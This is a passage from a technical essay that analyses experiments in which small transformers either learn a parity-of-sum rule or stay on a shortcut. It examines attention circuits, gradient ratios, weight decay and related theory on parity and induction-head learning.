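Pairing each of the ten odd numbers with each of the ten even numbers gives 100 pairs, and each pair in the wrong order lowers the OV score by about 0.017. A score of 0.80 therefore means that about 96 pairs are in the right order, and a score of zero means that 50 are.

| Average score | One layer, one head, *r* = 0.9 (trapped on the shortcut) | Two layers, two heads per layer, *r* = 0.9 (generalizing) | Two layers, two heads per layer, *r* = 0.5 (never generalizing) |
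|---|---|---|---|
| QK, highest during training | 0.987 | 0.979 | 0.295 |
| QK, end of training | 0.971 | 0.682 | 0.217 |
| OV, when QK is highest | 0.741 | 0.800 | 0.290 |
| OV, at generalization (or at the end, if there was none) | 0.628 | 0.864 | 0.284 |

At *r* = 0.9, the trapped and the generalizing models both develop a head that sorts the numbers almost perfectly by size, so the peak QK score doesn't predict which models will later give up the shortcut. The score then stays near its peak in the trapped models but falls to 0.68 in the generalizing ones. At *r* = 0.5, the two-layer models never develop a strong sorting head.

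The final QK score of the generalizing models varies a lot from run to run (standard deviation 0.225), so some probably still rank the numbers quite closely by size. The peak score is the maximum over every head and checkpoint, so in a model with four heads it may describe only one. We can't tell from the averages whether that head changed how it attends or whether other heads became more important.

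### The shortcut needs parity too

Chou and Hoang treat a high QK score as a sign of the shortcut and a high OV score as a sign of the intended rule. Judging from their averages, the QK score seems to separate the two rules better than the OV score does, though this inference goes further than their conclusions.

The generalizing models' OV score was already 0.80 when their QK score peaked, which is presumably when the shortcut was strongest. At that point, only about four of the OV circuit's 100 pairs still had to be corrected. This fits the simple sketch in which only the QK circuit has to change, and one OV circuit serves both rules because both depend on whether a number is odd or even.

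The reason to look at the QK circuit is even stronger in a one-layer model. Elhage and colleagues point out that once such a model's attention weights are fixed, the effect of reading a token depends only on that token. The OV circuit writes the same thing for 11 whether 11 is the largest number in the list or the smallest, so any preference within the head for the largest number has to come from the QK circuit.

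The OV score still distinguishes the two groups of models. It fell from 0.741 to 0.628 in the trapped models, but in the generalizing ones it ended near its maximum and hardly varied between runs. This may be because a shortcut head rarely needs the parity of small numbers. In a random list of five, the largest number is 9 or less only one time in 32, so training does little to make the head distinguish 2 from 3. The parity of the sum, by contrast, depends equally on every number. If this explanation is right, the missing pairs in the trapped models should mostly involve small numbers. Scoring small and large numbers separately would test this.

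An experiment on a related task also points to the QK circuit. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Such models usually memorise their training pairs long before they get new pairs right, a delay known as grokking. With ordinary attention, the delay lasted until about epoch 54,000 on average at a low learning rate and epoch 7,800 at a higher one. Yildirim also trained models with the attention weights fixed from the start at one third for each of the three input tokens, so that the QK circuit had no influence. All ten runs reached 100% accuracy on new pairs, and this accuracy rose together with training accuracy.

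The order of numbers doesn't affect their sum, so a model can add them without attending to some more than others. In this case, the freedom to vary attention seems to have slowed learning. For comparison, Yildirim used a task in which order does matter, combining two rearrangements of five objects, and uniform attention brought no meaningful speed-up. The addition experiment shows that learned attention can get in the way of learning a rule that weights every number equally. It doesn't show that forcing uniform attention would free Chou and Hoang's trapped models, because the early solution in the addition task is memorisation and not a shortcut.

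In some tasks, the OV circuit has more left to learn. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, trained one-layer models to predict a token from three groups of earlier positions, each with its own matrix that converts the tokens there into a prediction. The models learned one group at a time, acquiring each group's attention pattern and matrix together. A head that switches to a new group in this task therefore also needs a new OV circuit. The parity puzzle is unusual because both of its rules need the same fact about each number.

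### How much attention the largest number receives

Chou and Hoang also measured how much attention the final position gives to the largest number in a list, averaged over all heads and layers. The figures below are for shortcut-consistent input at the end of training, with the number of runs in brackets.

| Model | *r* | Generalizing runs | Other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 0.5 | 0.20 (10) | 0.07 (20) |
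| One layer, one head | 0.7 | 0.31 (2) | 0.93 (28) |
| One layer, one head | 0.9 | none | 0.99 (30) |
| Two layers, one head per layer | 0.7 | 0.18 (8) | 0.60 (22) |
| Two layers, one head per layer | 0.9 | 0.15 (16) | 0.54 (14) |
| Two layers, two heads per layer | 0.7 | 0.14 (13) | 0.57 (17) |
| Two layers, two heads per layer | 0.9 | 0.22 (23) | 0.62 (7) |

At the two higher ratios, generalizing models give the largest number far less attention than the other models do. Their attention to it is also close to what equal weighting would produce, which is 0.20 if a head attends evenly to the five numbers and 0.14 if it also includes the markers at the start and end of the list.

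This fits the idea that models move from attending to one number to attending to all five, but the averages can't establish it. With four heads, an average of 0.22 could come from four heads that each spread their attention evenly, or from one head that puts 0.9 on the largest number and three that put none there. Attention in the second layer is also harder to interpret, because the vector at the largest number's position may already contain information that the first layer collected from the rest of the list. The one-layer, one-head models at *r* = 0.5 avoid both problems. Their successful runs average 0.20, exactly an even share, but vary too much (standard deviation 0.13) for the match to be strong evidence.

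All these measurements use one fixed list for each split, so they describe how the models process that list, not lists in general. The separation between outcomes is probably too large to be a quirk of the list. In the trapped one-layer, one-head models, the 30 runs differ by less than 0.01 on average. Still, a list whose two largest numbers are close might give different values from one where a single number stands out.

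How strongly a model attends to a token can also be a poor guide to how much it uses the token. Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, trained one-layer models on sequences that mixed informative tokens with tokens common to every class. All the models reached almost the same near-zero loss. Some concentrated their attention on the informative tokens, while others attended to them weakly and still often predicted correctly. Raising the learning rate of the QK circuit sharpened attention without worsening the predictions.

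One circuit can make up for the other. When Vashisht and Ramaswamy held the attention on informative tokens at only 20%, the OV circuit in one type of model still brought the loss close to zero. Once the loss is that low, sharper attention barely reduces it, so training stops sharpening it. In their simplified mathematical model, the OV circuit's strength grows in proportion to $\log t$ and the QK circuit's in proportion to $\log^2 t$, where *t* is training time. The ratio of the two circuits' learning rates sets how fast one grows relative to the other.

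An attention weight of 0.15 on the largest number doesn't prove that the model doesn't use that number, and comparing weights between one-layer and two-layer models is especially risky. Chou and Hoang's comparison between models that generalized and models that didn't is safer, because both groups have the same architecture and training settings. The generalizing models' adversarial accuracy is separate evidence that they gave up the shortcut. The attention measurements help describe which parts of the input these models attend to, which accuracy alone can't show.

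Chou and Hoang say they found an association between attention moving away from the largest number and the change of rule. They didn't test whether the shift in attention caused the change, since they never forced that attention down during training to see whether the model would then generalize. Attention could equally well have drifted away because the rest of the network had already started to use the sum.

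### When robust heads appear

Chou and Hoang dated the change by finding the first checkpoint at which any head passed their ablation and patching test for a robust head. At *r* = 0.9, this happened on average at epoch 3,226 in two-layer models with one head per layer, and at epoch 960 in those with two heads per layer. They suggest that one head takes on the shortcut early, and that the training signal from the anti-shortcut examples then falls mainly on the other head, which learns the intended rule sooner.

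The larger number of heads accounts for much of the difference. A model with two heads per layer has four heads in total instead of two, so the first head to become robust tends to do so sooner. If heads became robust independently and at a constant rate, doubling their number would halve the average wait, from 3,226 epochs to about 1,610. The observed average of 960 is shorter still, but the runs vary widely, with standard deviations of 3,605 and 1,331 epochs, and the gap between 960 and 1,610 is only about one and a half times its standard error. The timing is therefore compatible with a division of labour but is weak evidence for it.

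In the experiment by Yüksel and colleagues, the heads divided the work only later in training. At first, all three attended to the most important group of positions. Then one head learned the second group, while the other two made up for its lost contribution to the first. By the end, each head attended to its own group. This split depended on small initial differences between the heads. When the researchers started them exactly alike, with all attention matrices at zero, every head learned the first group and the model never learned the others.

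If parity models behave the same way, we would expect both heads in a layer to learn the shortcut first and one to drop it later, rather than only one head learning it at all. The comparison is limited because the first pattern in Yüksel and colleagues' task remains part of the right answer, so some heads have to keep it. In the parity puzzle, a head that still passes on the largest number contributes nothing useful for the sum unless a later stage corrects for it.

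When the two-layer models generalised, 96–100% of their heads passed the test. This figure may overstate how completely the heads had reorganised, because perfect accuracy makes the test easier to pass. But if the labels are right, almost no head was still devoted to the shortcut, so any split between a shortcut head and an intended-rule head would have to be temporary.

Like the one-layer models, two-layer models could form a robust head and still fail to generalize. At *r* = 0.9, all 30 models with two heads per layer formed a robust head at some point, but only 23 generalized. With one head per layer, 27 formed a robust head and 16 generalized. The gap was largest at *r* = 0.5, where 23 of the 30 models with two heads per layer formed a robust head and none of them generalized. Some of those heads may have been computing a useful part of the sum that later stages never learned to use.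 Others may have counted as robust because small, accidental changes in accuracy had the right sign.

### When the shortcut depends on position

In a second version of the puzzle, the shortcut is the parity of the first number in the list instead of the largest, so a head has to find the relevant number by its position rather than its size. The success rates are surprisingly similar to those in the first version. Models with two layers and two heads per layer generalized in 0%, 67% and 77% of runs at *r* = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, while one-layer, one-head models generalized in 3%, 23% and 7%.

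The QK score isn't useful here, because a head can read the first number without ranking numbers by size. Chou and Hoang instead tracked the attention on the first position. In the two-layer, two-head models at *r* = 0.9, this attention peaked at 0.67 on average and had fallen to 0.31 by the time the models generalized. Attention again moved away from the number that the shortcut relies on, but the standard deviation at generalization was 0.35, so individual runs must have differed widely. The OV parity score was 0.81 at the end of training.

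The one-layer, one-head models at *r* = 0.9 don't fit this pattern. Their attention on the first position peaked at only 0.10 on average, even though almost all of them failed to generalize. Chou and Hoang suggest that these models carry out the shortcut through their embeddings (the vectors that represent each token and position) rather than by concentrating attention. That can't be the whole explanation, because a one-layer model gives its answer from the final position, and only attention can bring information about the first number there. A weight of 0.10 might be enough if the other numbers received even less, or if the OV circuit and the MLP amplified a weak signal. Vashisht and Ramaswamy's models similarly made correct predictions from weak attention.

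Ablation gives some evidence that attention mattered despite the low weight. Zeroing attention in the trapped one-layer models raised adversarial accuracy by 0.42, though guessing alone could account for that rise. In the generalizing models with two layers and two heads per layer, zeroing attention lowered adversarial accuracy by 0.28. Guessing can't fully explain the opposite signs, because accuracy falls towards 50% only if it started higher, so attention must have been helping the generalizing models get adversarial lists right. The drop varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.30. A perfect model that lost all access to the numbers would drop by 0.50, so in many runs either the ablation must have left part of the solution working or the model was no longer perfect when Chou and Hoang tested it.

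## Why would training replace a shortcut that already fits most of the data?

Learning the sum improves a model's answers on the anti-shortcut examples, but this doesn't explain why Chou and Hoang's two-layer models switched more often when the shortcut was more reliable. A more reliable shortcut leaves fewer mistakes to correct, so we might expect the models to switch less often.

### Gradient amplification

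The loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are. The gradient is how steeply the loss changes with each weight, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction to reduce the loss. Chou and Hoang suggest that once a model gets the shortcut-consistent examples right with high confidence, the loss on those examples falls almost to zero and they stop contributing to the gradient. They call this shortcut saturation. The anti-shortcut examples still produce large gradients, which they think come to dominate training and push the attention heads towards the intended rule.

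To look for this effect, they computed one gradient on held-out shortcut-consistent lists and another on the adversarial split. The cosine similarity of the two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. The gradient ratio is the size of the adversarial gradient divided by the size of the shortcut-consistent one. The averages below are from the end of training on the largest-number task.

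| Model | *r* | Cosine similarity | Gradient ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 0.5 | −0.46 | 1.00 |
| One layer, one head | 0.7 | −0.95 | 2.37 |
| One layer, one head | 0.9 | −0.98 | 8.84 |
| Two layers, one head per layer | 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.04 |
| Two layers, two heads per layer | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| Two layers, two heads per layer | 0.7 | −0.50 | 2.57 |
| Two layers, two heads per layer | 0.9 | −0.08 | 16.82 |

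Early in training, the gradients were almost exactly opposed in every configuration. They stayed strongly opposed in runs that did not generalize, but not in runs that did. In two-layer, two-head models at *r* = 0.9, the final cosine similarity between them averaged 0.10 in runs that generalized and −0.65 in runs that did not. At *r* = 0.7, the averages were −0.09 and −0.81.

The two-layer models at *r* = 0.5 are an exception to this pattern. With two heads per layer, the conflict ended in 28 of 30 runs, yet none generalized. Chou and Hoang conclude that ending the conflict isn't enough for generalization, and that these models lacked the amplification seen at higher ratios.

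That case has a simpler reading. At *r* = 0.5, the parity of the largest number does not help predict the label. A model that ignores this parity should do equally badly on both held-out splits, which are effectively two samples of lists for that model. The gradients would then be about the same size and should not oppose each other, whether the model had memorised its training lists or learned nothing.

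The timing of the measurements is another problem. Most of the two-layer, two-head runs at *r* = 0.9 had generalized by the end of training, so their average ratio of 16.8 mostly reflects models after the switch and can't be used to judge how strong the push was beforehand. The ratio also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12.7.

### What a pure shortcut model does

A short calculation shows what the gradients should look like in a model that has learned only the shortcut. Suppose it gives the shortcut's answer a probability *p* on every list. The loss on one list is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so the average over the training set is

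$$L(p) = -r \ln p - (1-r)\ln(1-p).$$

A pure shortcut model has the lowest average loss when its confidence $p$ in the shortcut's answer equals $r$, the fraction of lists that fit the shortcut. At $r = 0.9$, it should therefore be 90% confident on every list. Its loss is then 0.105 on shortcut-consistent lists and 2.303 on anti-shortcut lists, which averages to 0.325. The loss on shortcut-consistent lists is small but stays above zero, because higher confidence would raise the average loss through the anti-shortcut lists by more than it lowered it through the shortcut-consistent ones.

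Now write *z* for the model's score in favour of the shortcut's answer, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The derivative of the loss with respect to *z* is $-(1-p)$ on a shortcut-consistent list and $+p$ on an anti-shortcut list. At $p = r$, the sizes are $1-r$ and $r$, and the signs are opposite. The ratio per example is therefore

$$\frac{r}{1-r},$$

which is 1 at *r* = 0.5, 2.33 at *r* = 0.7 and 9 at *r* = 0.9. The one-layer, one-head models had ratios of 1.00, 2.37 and 8.84. At the two higher ratios, where almost all of them were trapped, their gradients were also almost exactly opposed, as this calculation predicts.

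But the training set contains nine times as many shortcut-consistent lists. Weighted by their share of the data, the majority contributes $r(1-r)$ to the gradient and the minority contributes $(1-r)r$. Both are 0.09 at *r* = 0.9, and they cancel. When a model has settled on the shortcut and the net gradient on its confidence is zero, the gradient per list should be nine times as large for the minority as for the majority. A large minority gradient therefore doesn't by itself move a model off the shortcut.

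Chou and Hoang also arrive at $r/(1-r)$, but by counting examples, and they treat it as a lower bound. Their two held-out splits are the same size, though, so the number of training examples can affect the measured ratio only through the model's confidence. A model that was 94% confident in the shortcut would have a ratio of about 16. It could become that confident by memorising some of the anti-shortcut training lists, because those lists would then no longer limit its confidence in the shortcut on new lists.

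The two groups cancel only along the shortcut. Suppose that part of the network begins to compute the sum and adds a little to the score of the correct label. This lowers the loss on both kinds of list, so their contributions add up to $2r(1-r)$. With balanced data the total would be 1/2, so the shortcut multiplies the push towards the intended rule by

$$\frac{2r(1-r)}{1/2} = 4r(1-r).$$

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, derive the same factor for a network in which one part has learned the shortcut as well as it can and the rest outputs almost nothing. The factor is 0.84 at *r* = 0.7 and 0.36 at *r* = 0.9. Training can replace a shortcut because a steady push towards the rule remains even after the shortcut has settled. But the majority supplies half of that push, and the whole push weakens as the shortcut becomes more reliable.

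Qiu and colleagues saw this slowdown when they trained small networks without attention on strings of +1s and −1s. In one version, the label was the product of ten of the entries (a form of parity) and the shortcut was the product of four others. The networks learned the shortcut first. Making the shortcut more reliable had little effect up to a point, after which the time needed to learn the rule rose steeply. Even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time, the networks eventually fitted the rule perfectly.

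These results fit the switch but not the higher success rate at *r* = 0.9. Two design differences could matter. Qiu and colleagues mainly used fresh examples throughout training, while Chou and Hoang trained their models on the same 16,384 lists thousands of times. Also, the shortcut in Qiu and colleagues' strings used different entries from the rule, whereas the largest number in each of Chou and Hoang's lists is also one of the five numbers in the sum.

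### A test with three classes

Chou and Hoang ran two more tasks in which the label is the remainder when the sum is divided by 3. The shortcut is the remainder of the first number in one task and of the largest number in the other. An uninformative shortcut would match the label a third of the time, so *r* = 0.33 is the uninformative setting in these tasks. At *r* = 0.15, the shortcut is informative because it is right less often than chance. Each setting had 30 runs.

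| Shortcut | Model | *r* = 0.15 | *r* = 0.33 | *r* = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | One layer, one head | 23% | 37% | 37% |
| First number | One layer, two heads | 30% | 0% | 7% |
| First number | Two layers, one head per layer | 83% | 0% | 80% |
| First number | Two layers, two heads per layer | 93% | 0% | 90% |
| Largest number | One layer, one head | 27% | 7% | 50% |
| Largest number | One layer, two heads | 0% | 0% | 7% |
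| Largest number | Two layers, one head per layer | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Largest number | Two layers, two heads per layer | 27% | 3% | 17% |

On the first-number task, none of the 60 two-layer runs generalized at the uninformative ratio, but 80–93% did at the other two ratios. Chou and Hoang infer that generalization depends on how far *r* is from chance, in either direction. They suggest that one group of examples eventually saturates and the other group's gradient is amplified.

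That explanation fits the three-class results poorly. If the two wrong remainders are equally likely, the ratio of the average gradients in a pure shortcut model is still $r/(1-r)$. At *r* = 0.5 the ratio is 1, so there should be no amplification, yet 90% of the two-layer, two-head models generalized. At *r* = 0.15 it is 0.18, so the shortcut-consistent examples should have the larger gradient, yet 93% generalized. These ratios are predictions, because Chou and Hoang measured gradients only on the two-class, largest-number task.

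A model that uses only the shortcut also can't saturate. At *r* = 0.5, it can be only 50% confident, which leaves a loss of 0.69 on the examples it gets right. At *r* = 0.15, it does best by giving the shortcut's answer a probability of 15% and each of the others 42.5%, which leaves a loss of at least 0.86 on the majority of examples. The loss can't approach zero on either the examples the shortcut gets right or those it gets wrong until the model learns the intended rule or memorizes the training lists.

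### Does the shortcut use up capacity?

Chou and Hoang explain why depth helped on the two-class tasks in terms of capacity, meaning how much a network can represent at once. In a one-layer model, the shortcut and the rule would have to compete for the same weights. A second layer could learn the rule while the first kept the shortcut.

The three-class, first-number results only partly support this. Depth helped a lot when the shortcut was informative. But at *r* = 0.33, 11 of the 30 one-layer, one-head models generalized and none of the two-layer models did. Adding a second head to the one-layer model also reduced its successes from 11 to none. Competition with a shortcut can't explain why the larger models failed, because there was no useful shortcut at that ratio.

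On the largest-number task, the order reversed. The smallest model had the best result, 50%, and no two-layer configuration exceeded 27%. The reversal persisted with stronger weight decay. The smallest model succeeded in 11 of 30 runs at *r* = 0.5, and no two-layer configuration succeeded more than once at any ratio. Chou and Hoang say they have no explanation for the reversal and call the capacity threshold their least portable finding.

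Their claim that the effect of *r* holds on all four tasks is stronger, though the evidence for the last task is thin. For the two-layer, two-head models, chance would produce a gap like the one between eight successes at *r* = 0.15 and one at *r* = 0.33 about one time in 40, and a gap like the one between five and one at *r* = 0.50 about one time in five.

Larger models might do worse at the uninformative ratios because they memorise more easily. Once a model has memorised every training list, its loss is almost zero, so further training does little to move it towards the rule. Accuracy on the training lists would distinguish a model that memorised everything from one that learned nothing, whereas both would score at chance on the two held-out splits.

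### Could the shortcut help the model learn parity?

Alternatively, the shortcut may help because the model learns something from it that the intended rule also needs. Parity is unusually hard to learn in small steps. If the numbers are independent and equally likely to be odd or even, knowing the parity of four of them doesn't help predict the parity of all five, so learning only part of the rule doesn't reduce the model's loss.

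Theoretical work shows that skewed data can remove this obstacle. In *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025) study strings of *d* bits whose label depends on only a few of them. If each bit is biased slightly toward one value by a random amount, each relevant bit typically correlates with the label on its own. They prove that a two-layer network can then learn any such function, including parities, from about $d^2$ examples.

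The order of the examples can matter too. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) studies data in which a tiny fraction of the strings are skewed towards one value and the rest are balanced. A network that trains on the skewed strings first can learn a parity in roughly $d$ steps. Under certain assumptions about noise in training, networks of similar size that see the same data in random order need at least about $d^2$ steps.

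However, according to *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023), a network trained only on skewed examples does not learn to compute parity on balanced strings, because it has seen almost no strings with similar numbers of each value. It can learn from the skewed data which bits matter, but it needs balanced data to learn the full function.

Chou and Hoang's data is skewed differently. In the two-class task with the first number as the shortcut, the correlation between the first number's parity and the label is $2r-1$, or 0.8 at *r* = 0.9. The other four numbers are uncorrelated with the label, and so is any combination of two, three or four numbers. When the largest number is the shortcut, each position holds it about a fifth of the time, so each has a correlation of about 0.16 with the label. The theorem about random skew requires a signal from every relevant input,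 which the first-number task doesn't provide. Yet the two-layer, two-head models did equally well on both tasks at *r* = 0.9.

Transformers have an advantage over the networks in these proofs because they use the same embedding table and OV circuits at every position. To use the parity of the first number, a model has to learn which of the 20 integers are odd, and it can then apply this to the other four numbers. The OV scores fit this idea because they were already high when the shortcut was strongest, but stayed low in the two-layer models at *r* = 0.5. The three-class results fit too, because any informative shortcut, even one that is usually wrong, would teach a model about remainders.

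This would also explain why Qiu and colleagues found only harm from the shortcut. In their networks, the shortcut and the rule used different entries of the string, and each entry had its own weights, so learning one did not help the network learn the other.

Even so, the shortcut would supply only part of what the model needs. Theorists call a function a staircase when each useful combination adds one input to the previous one, as in $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$. Networks learn staircases much faster than parities because each step they learn makes the next one easier to find. In the first-number task, the model has to go from one number to all five with no steps in between, and knowing the parity of each number doesn't tell it how to combine them.

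The idea that the shortcut teaches parity seems to fit the two-layer results better than amplification does, but the evidence for it is only correlational. It also doesn't explain some results, such as the weak performance of two-layer models on the three-class, largest-number task. A direct test would be to start two-layer models with embeddings that already mark each integer as odd or even, then train them at *r* = 0.5. These models should generalize more often without the shortcut if it helps by teaching parity, but they should still fail if amplification is essential.

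### When a shortcut suppresses the rule

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that training favours the shortcut under certain conditions. It analyses a two-layer network without attention that trains on strings of *d* entries, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two entries are equal (XOR, or two-bit parity). The third entry is the shortcut and matches the label in a fraction *r* of examples. Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small batch of fresh examples.

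Both features grow exponentially at first, but because the shortcut predicts the label from a single entry, the initial push towards it is about $\sqrt{d}$ times larger than the push towards XOR. Once the network becomes confident in the shortcut, the gradients from the majority examples shrink and XOR almost stops growing. By the time the network would have learned XOR without the shortcut, its accuracy is close to 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and close to 0% on those that contradict it.

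The proof requires a maximally strong correlation, here meaning that the minority's share of the data shrinks towards zero faster than $1/\log d$ as *d* grows. Confidence in the shortcut then keeps rising because there are too few anti-shortcut examples to limit it. A fixed minority share limits that confidence, as in the calculation for pure shortcut models. In simulations with 100 entries, LaBonte and Muthukumar found that XOR could overtake the shortcut if the minority was large enough, with several neurons learning XOR around step 500. In a run with *r* = 0.9, the shortcut remained dominant.

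They also work out how long the takeover would take in a simplified model of a single neuron. Once the shortcut has settled, the neuron's XOR component grows exponentially at the rate

$$R = 2r(1-r)\,\ln\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

The factor $2r(1-r)$ is the combined push from the two groups. The logarithm is the square of the neuron's output weight, which grew while the neuron was learning the shortcut. A larger output weight passes a larger gradient back to the neuron's input weights, so here learning the shortcut also speeds up learning the rule that replaces it.

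| *r* | Growth rate *R* | Time for XOR to overtake the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 12.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 12.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 59.0 |

These times are the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, and they assume that the XOR component starts at 0.01. Going from 0.7 to 0.9 makes almost no difference, because the weaker push and the larger output weight offset each other. At 0.99, the takeover takes almost five times as long. Qiu and colleagues observed a similar pattern in whole networks, with little delay up to a threshold and a steep rise after it.

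The formula doesn't extend to balanced data. Its rate goes to zero as *r* approaches 0.5, but only because the simplified neuron gets all its output weight from the shortcut. Real networks can learn XOR without a shortcut.

The theorem doesn't contradict Chou and Hoang's results. It covers a limited period of training and a minority close to zero, whereas their models trained for 15,000 epochs with a minority of 10%. The tasks also differ in how hard the rule is to learn without a shortcut. A two-layer network readily learns XOR without one, so a shortcut can help little and can easily interfere. Chou and Hoang's two-layer models rarely learned the sum at *r* = 0.5, so a shortcut could help much more.

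### Weight decay and circuit efficiency

Research on grokking, the long delay between memorising the training examples and getting new ones right, offers another reason for one circuit to replace another. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues analysed the circuit that forms during this delay, and Varma and colleagues proposed that grokking happens because weight decay favours the more efficient circuit, meaning the one that produces the same outputs with smaller weights.

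As a toy example, suppose a circuit's contribution to the correct label's score is the product of two weights, and weight decay penalises the sum of their squares. The smallest penalty for contributing a score of 10 is 20, with both weights set to $\sqrt{10}$. If a memorising circuit gets only a third as much score from the same weights, its smallest penalty for a score of 10 is 60. Moving one point of score from the memorising circuit to the first circuit lowers the penalty by 4 without changing any prediction, so weight decay favours moving all of the score.

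Memorising also takes up more of the model's capacity as the training set grows, because the model has more to store. A general rule needs about the same capacity however many examples there are. With enough data, the rule should therefore need less capacity than memorising, even if the model takes longer to find it.

A model that has memorised its training set gets every example right, so the loss does little to change it and weight decay can determine which solution it ends up with. But a model that follows a shortcut at *r* = 0.9 still gets a tenth of the examples wrong, so the loss alone favours the intended rule, even if the rule needs larger weights. The shortcut may well need smaller weights than the rule, since it only has to look up one number, and weight decay would then favour the shortcut.

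Circuit efficiency applies more directly to a model that follows the shortcut and memorises the exceptions. Such a model fits all the training data, just as the intended rule does. It would have to memorise about 4,900 lists at *r* = 0.7 but only about 1,640 at *r* = 0.9, so memorising should be more efficient at the higher ratio, and models should learn the rule less often. Chou and Hoang's two-layer models instead learned it more often at the higher ratio on both two-class tasks at the lower weight decay, so efficiency alone can't explain why a more reliable shortcut helped them.

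In Chou and Hoang's runs on the three-class, first-number task, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.4 lowered success rates. For two-layer, two-head models, they fell from 93% to 57% at *r* = 0.15 and from 90% to 60% at *r* = 0.5. With one head per layer, they fell from 83% to 37% and from 80% to 40%, respectively. This is partial evidence against the idea that the intended rule is the most efficient circuit available, because stronger decay should help such a circuit.

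On the two-class, largest-number task, 15 of the 21 two-layer, two-head runs that succeeded at *r* = 0.9 under stronger decay later fell back to near-shortcut performance. We would expect this if the shortcut needs smaller weights than the intended rule and the weight penalty is heavy enough to outweigh the shortcut's extra mistakes. Unstable training could also cause the collapse. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to measure the size of the weights in each circuit and include runs without weight decay, which would show whether the switch depends on it at all.

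## How does the training data decide which circuit forms?

Chou and Hoang varied how often their training data contradicted the shortcut. But the data can influence which rule a model learns even when every training example fits both rules. Kawata and colleagues study this case using their trigger-copying task, where a positional shortcut and an induction head both get every training example right. Their model is simple enough that they can calculate how strongly training on the data encodes each rule in the weights.

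### Two ways to copy a token

Each sequence consists of a gap of filler tokens, the trigger, the answer token, a second gap and the trigger again. In training, both gaps in a sequence have the same length $\ell$. The second trigger is then at position $T = 2\ell + 3$ and the answer is at position $\ell + 2$, so the positional shortcut is to read position $(T+1)/2$.

Unequal gaps separate the two rules:

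| | First gap | Second gap | Second trigger | Answer | Where the shortcut reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3 | 3 | Position 9 | Position 5 | Position 5 |
| Test | 1 | 5 | Position 9 | Position 3 | Position 5 |
| Test | 5 | 1 | Position 9 | Position 7 | Position 5 |

An induction head reads the token after the first trigger, so it gets all three right.

### What one training step writes into the query-key matrix

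The theory covers a transformer with a single attention layer. The vector at each position has three blocks, which record the position, its token and the previous token. The third block supplies the information that a previous-token head would otherwise provide, so one layer is enough for induction. All weights start at zero. Training consists of one large gradient step on the value matrix and then one on the query-key matrix.

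After the first step, the value matrix raises the score of the tokens it reads. Attention is still uniform, so the second step increases attention to the positions that would help produce the right answer, namely position $\ell+2$, which holds the answer, and position $\ell+3$, whose third block records it. The step adds the product of the vectors at these positions with the vector at the reading position $T$. Filler and answer tokens vary between sequences, so their contributions mostly average out, while those of the positions and the trigger remain.

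Write $p_i$ for the vector that marks position $i$, and $e_w^{\text{cur}}$ and $e_w^{\text{prev}}$ for the vectors that mark trigger $w$ as the current or the previous token. With one trigger and one gap length, the query-key matrix becomes proportional to

$$\frac{1}{T}\Big[\underbrace{(p_{\ell+2}+p_{\ell+3})\,p_T^{\top}}_{\text{positional shortcut}} + \underbrace{e_w^{\text{prev}}\,(e_w^{\text{cur}})^{\top}}_{\text{induction head}}\Big] + \text{cross terms}.$$

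The first term makes a model at position $T$ attend to positions $\ell+2$ and $\ell+3$. The second makes the model attend to any position just after a $w$ when the current token is $w$. Both terms have the same strength because the same examples produce both. The factor $1/T$ comes from the uniform attention, which gives each position a smaller share in a longer sequence. The cross terms link positions to trigger tokens, and Kawata and colleagues leave them out when explaining the mechanism.

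If the gap length varies, the two terms no longer grow together. Sequences with a gap of 3 link position 9 to position 5, while sequences with a gap of 4 link position 11 to position 6, so each gap length strengthens only its own link. All sequences with trigger $w$ strengthen the same trigger match, whatever their gap. If a fraction $q_\ell$ of the sequences have gap $\ell$, each position link has strength $q_\ell/T(\ell)$, and the trigger match has the sum of these strengths over all gaps. Several triggers weaken induction, because each needs its own match and appears in only some sequences. With $N_{\text{trg}}$ equally common triggers, each match gets $1/N_{\text{trg}}$ of the sum.

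Kawata and colleagues illustrate this with two triggers, comparing a fixed gap of 3 with gaps spread evenly from 3 to 8. Without the cross terms, the formulas give these strengths:

| | Gap of 3 | Gaps of 3 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest position link | 0.111 | 0.019 |
| Match for each trigger | 0.056 | 0.038 |

Spreading the gaps cuts the strongest position link to a sixth of its strength. The trigger match also weakens, because the sequences are longer on average, but only by about a third. As a result, the position link goes from twice as strong as the trigger match to half as strong. The trained matrices show the same reversal, with a prominent link from position 9 to position 5 without spread gaps and a dominant trigger match with them.

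### The max-sum ratio

Kawata and colleagues summarize the gap lengths with a single number, the max-sum ratio:

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

It compares the strongest position link with the sum of all of them, using $\ell$ in place of $T$ because the two are roughly proportional. With a single gap length, the ratio is 1. For gaps spread evenly from 3 to 8, it is

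$$R = \frac{1/3}{1/3+1/4+1/5+1/6+1/7+1/8} = \frac{0.333}{1.218} \approx 0.27.$$

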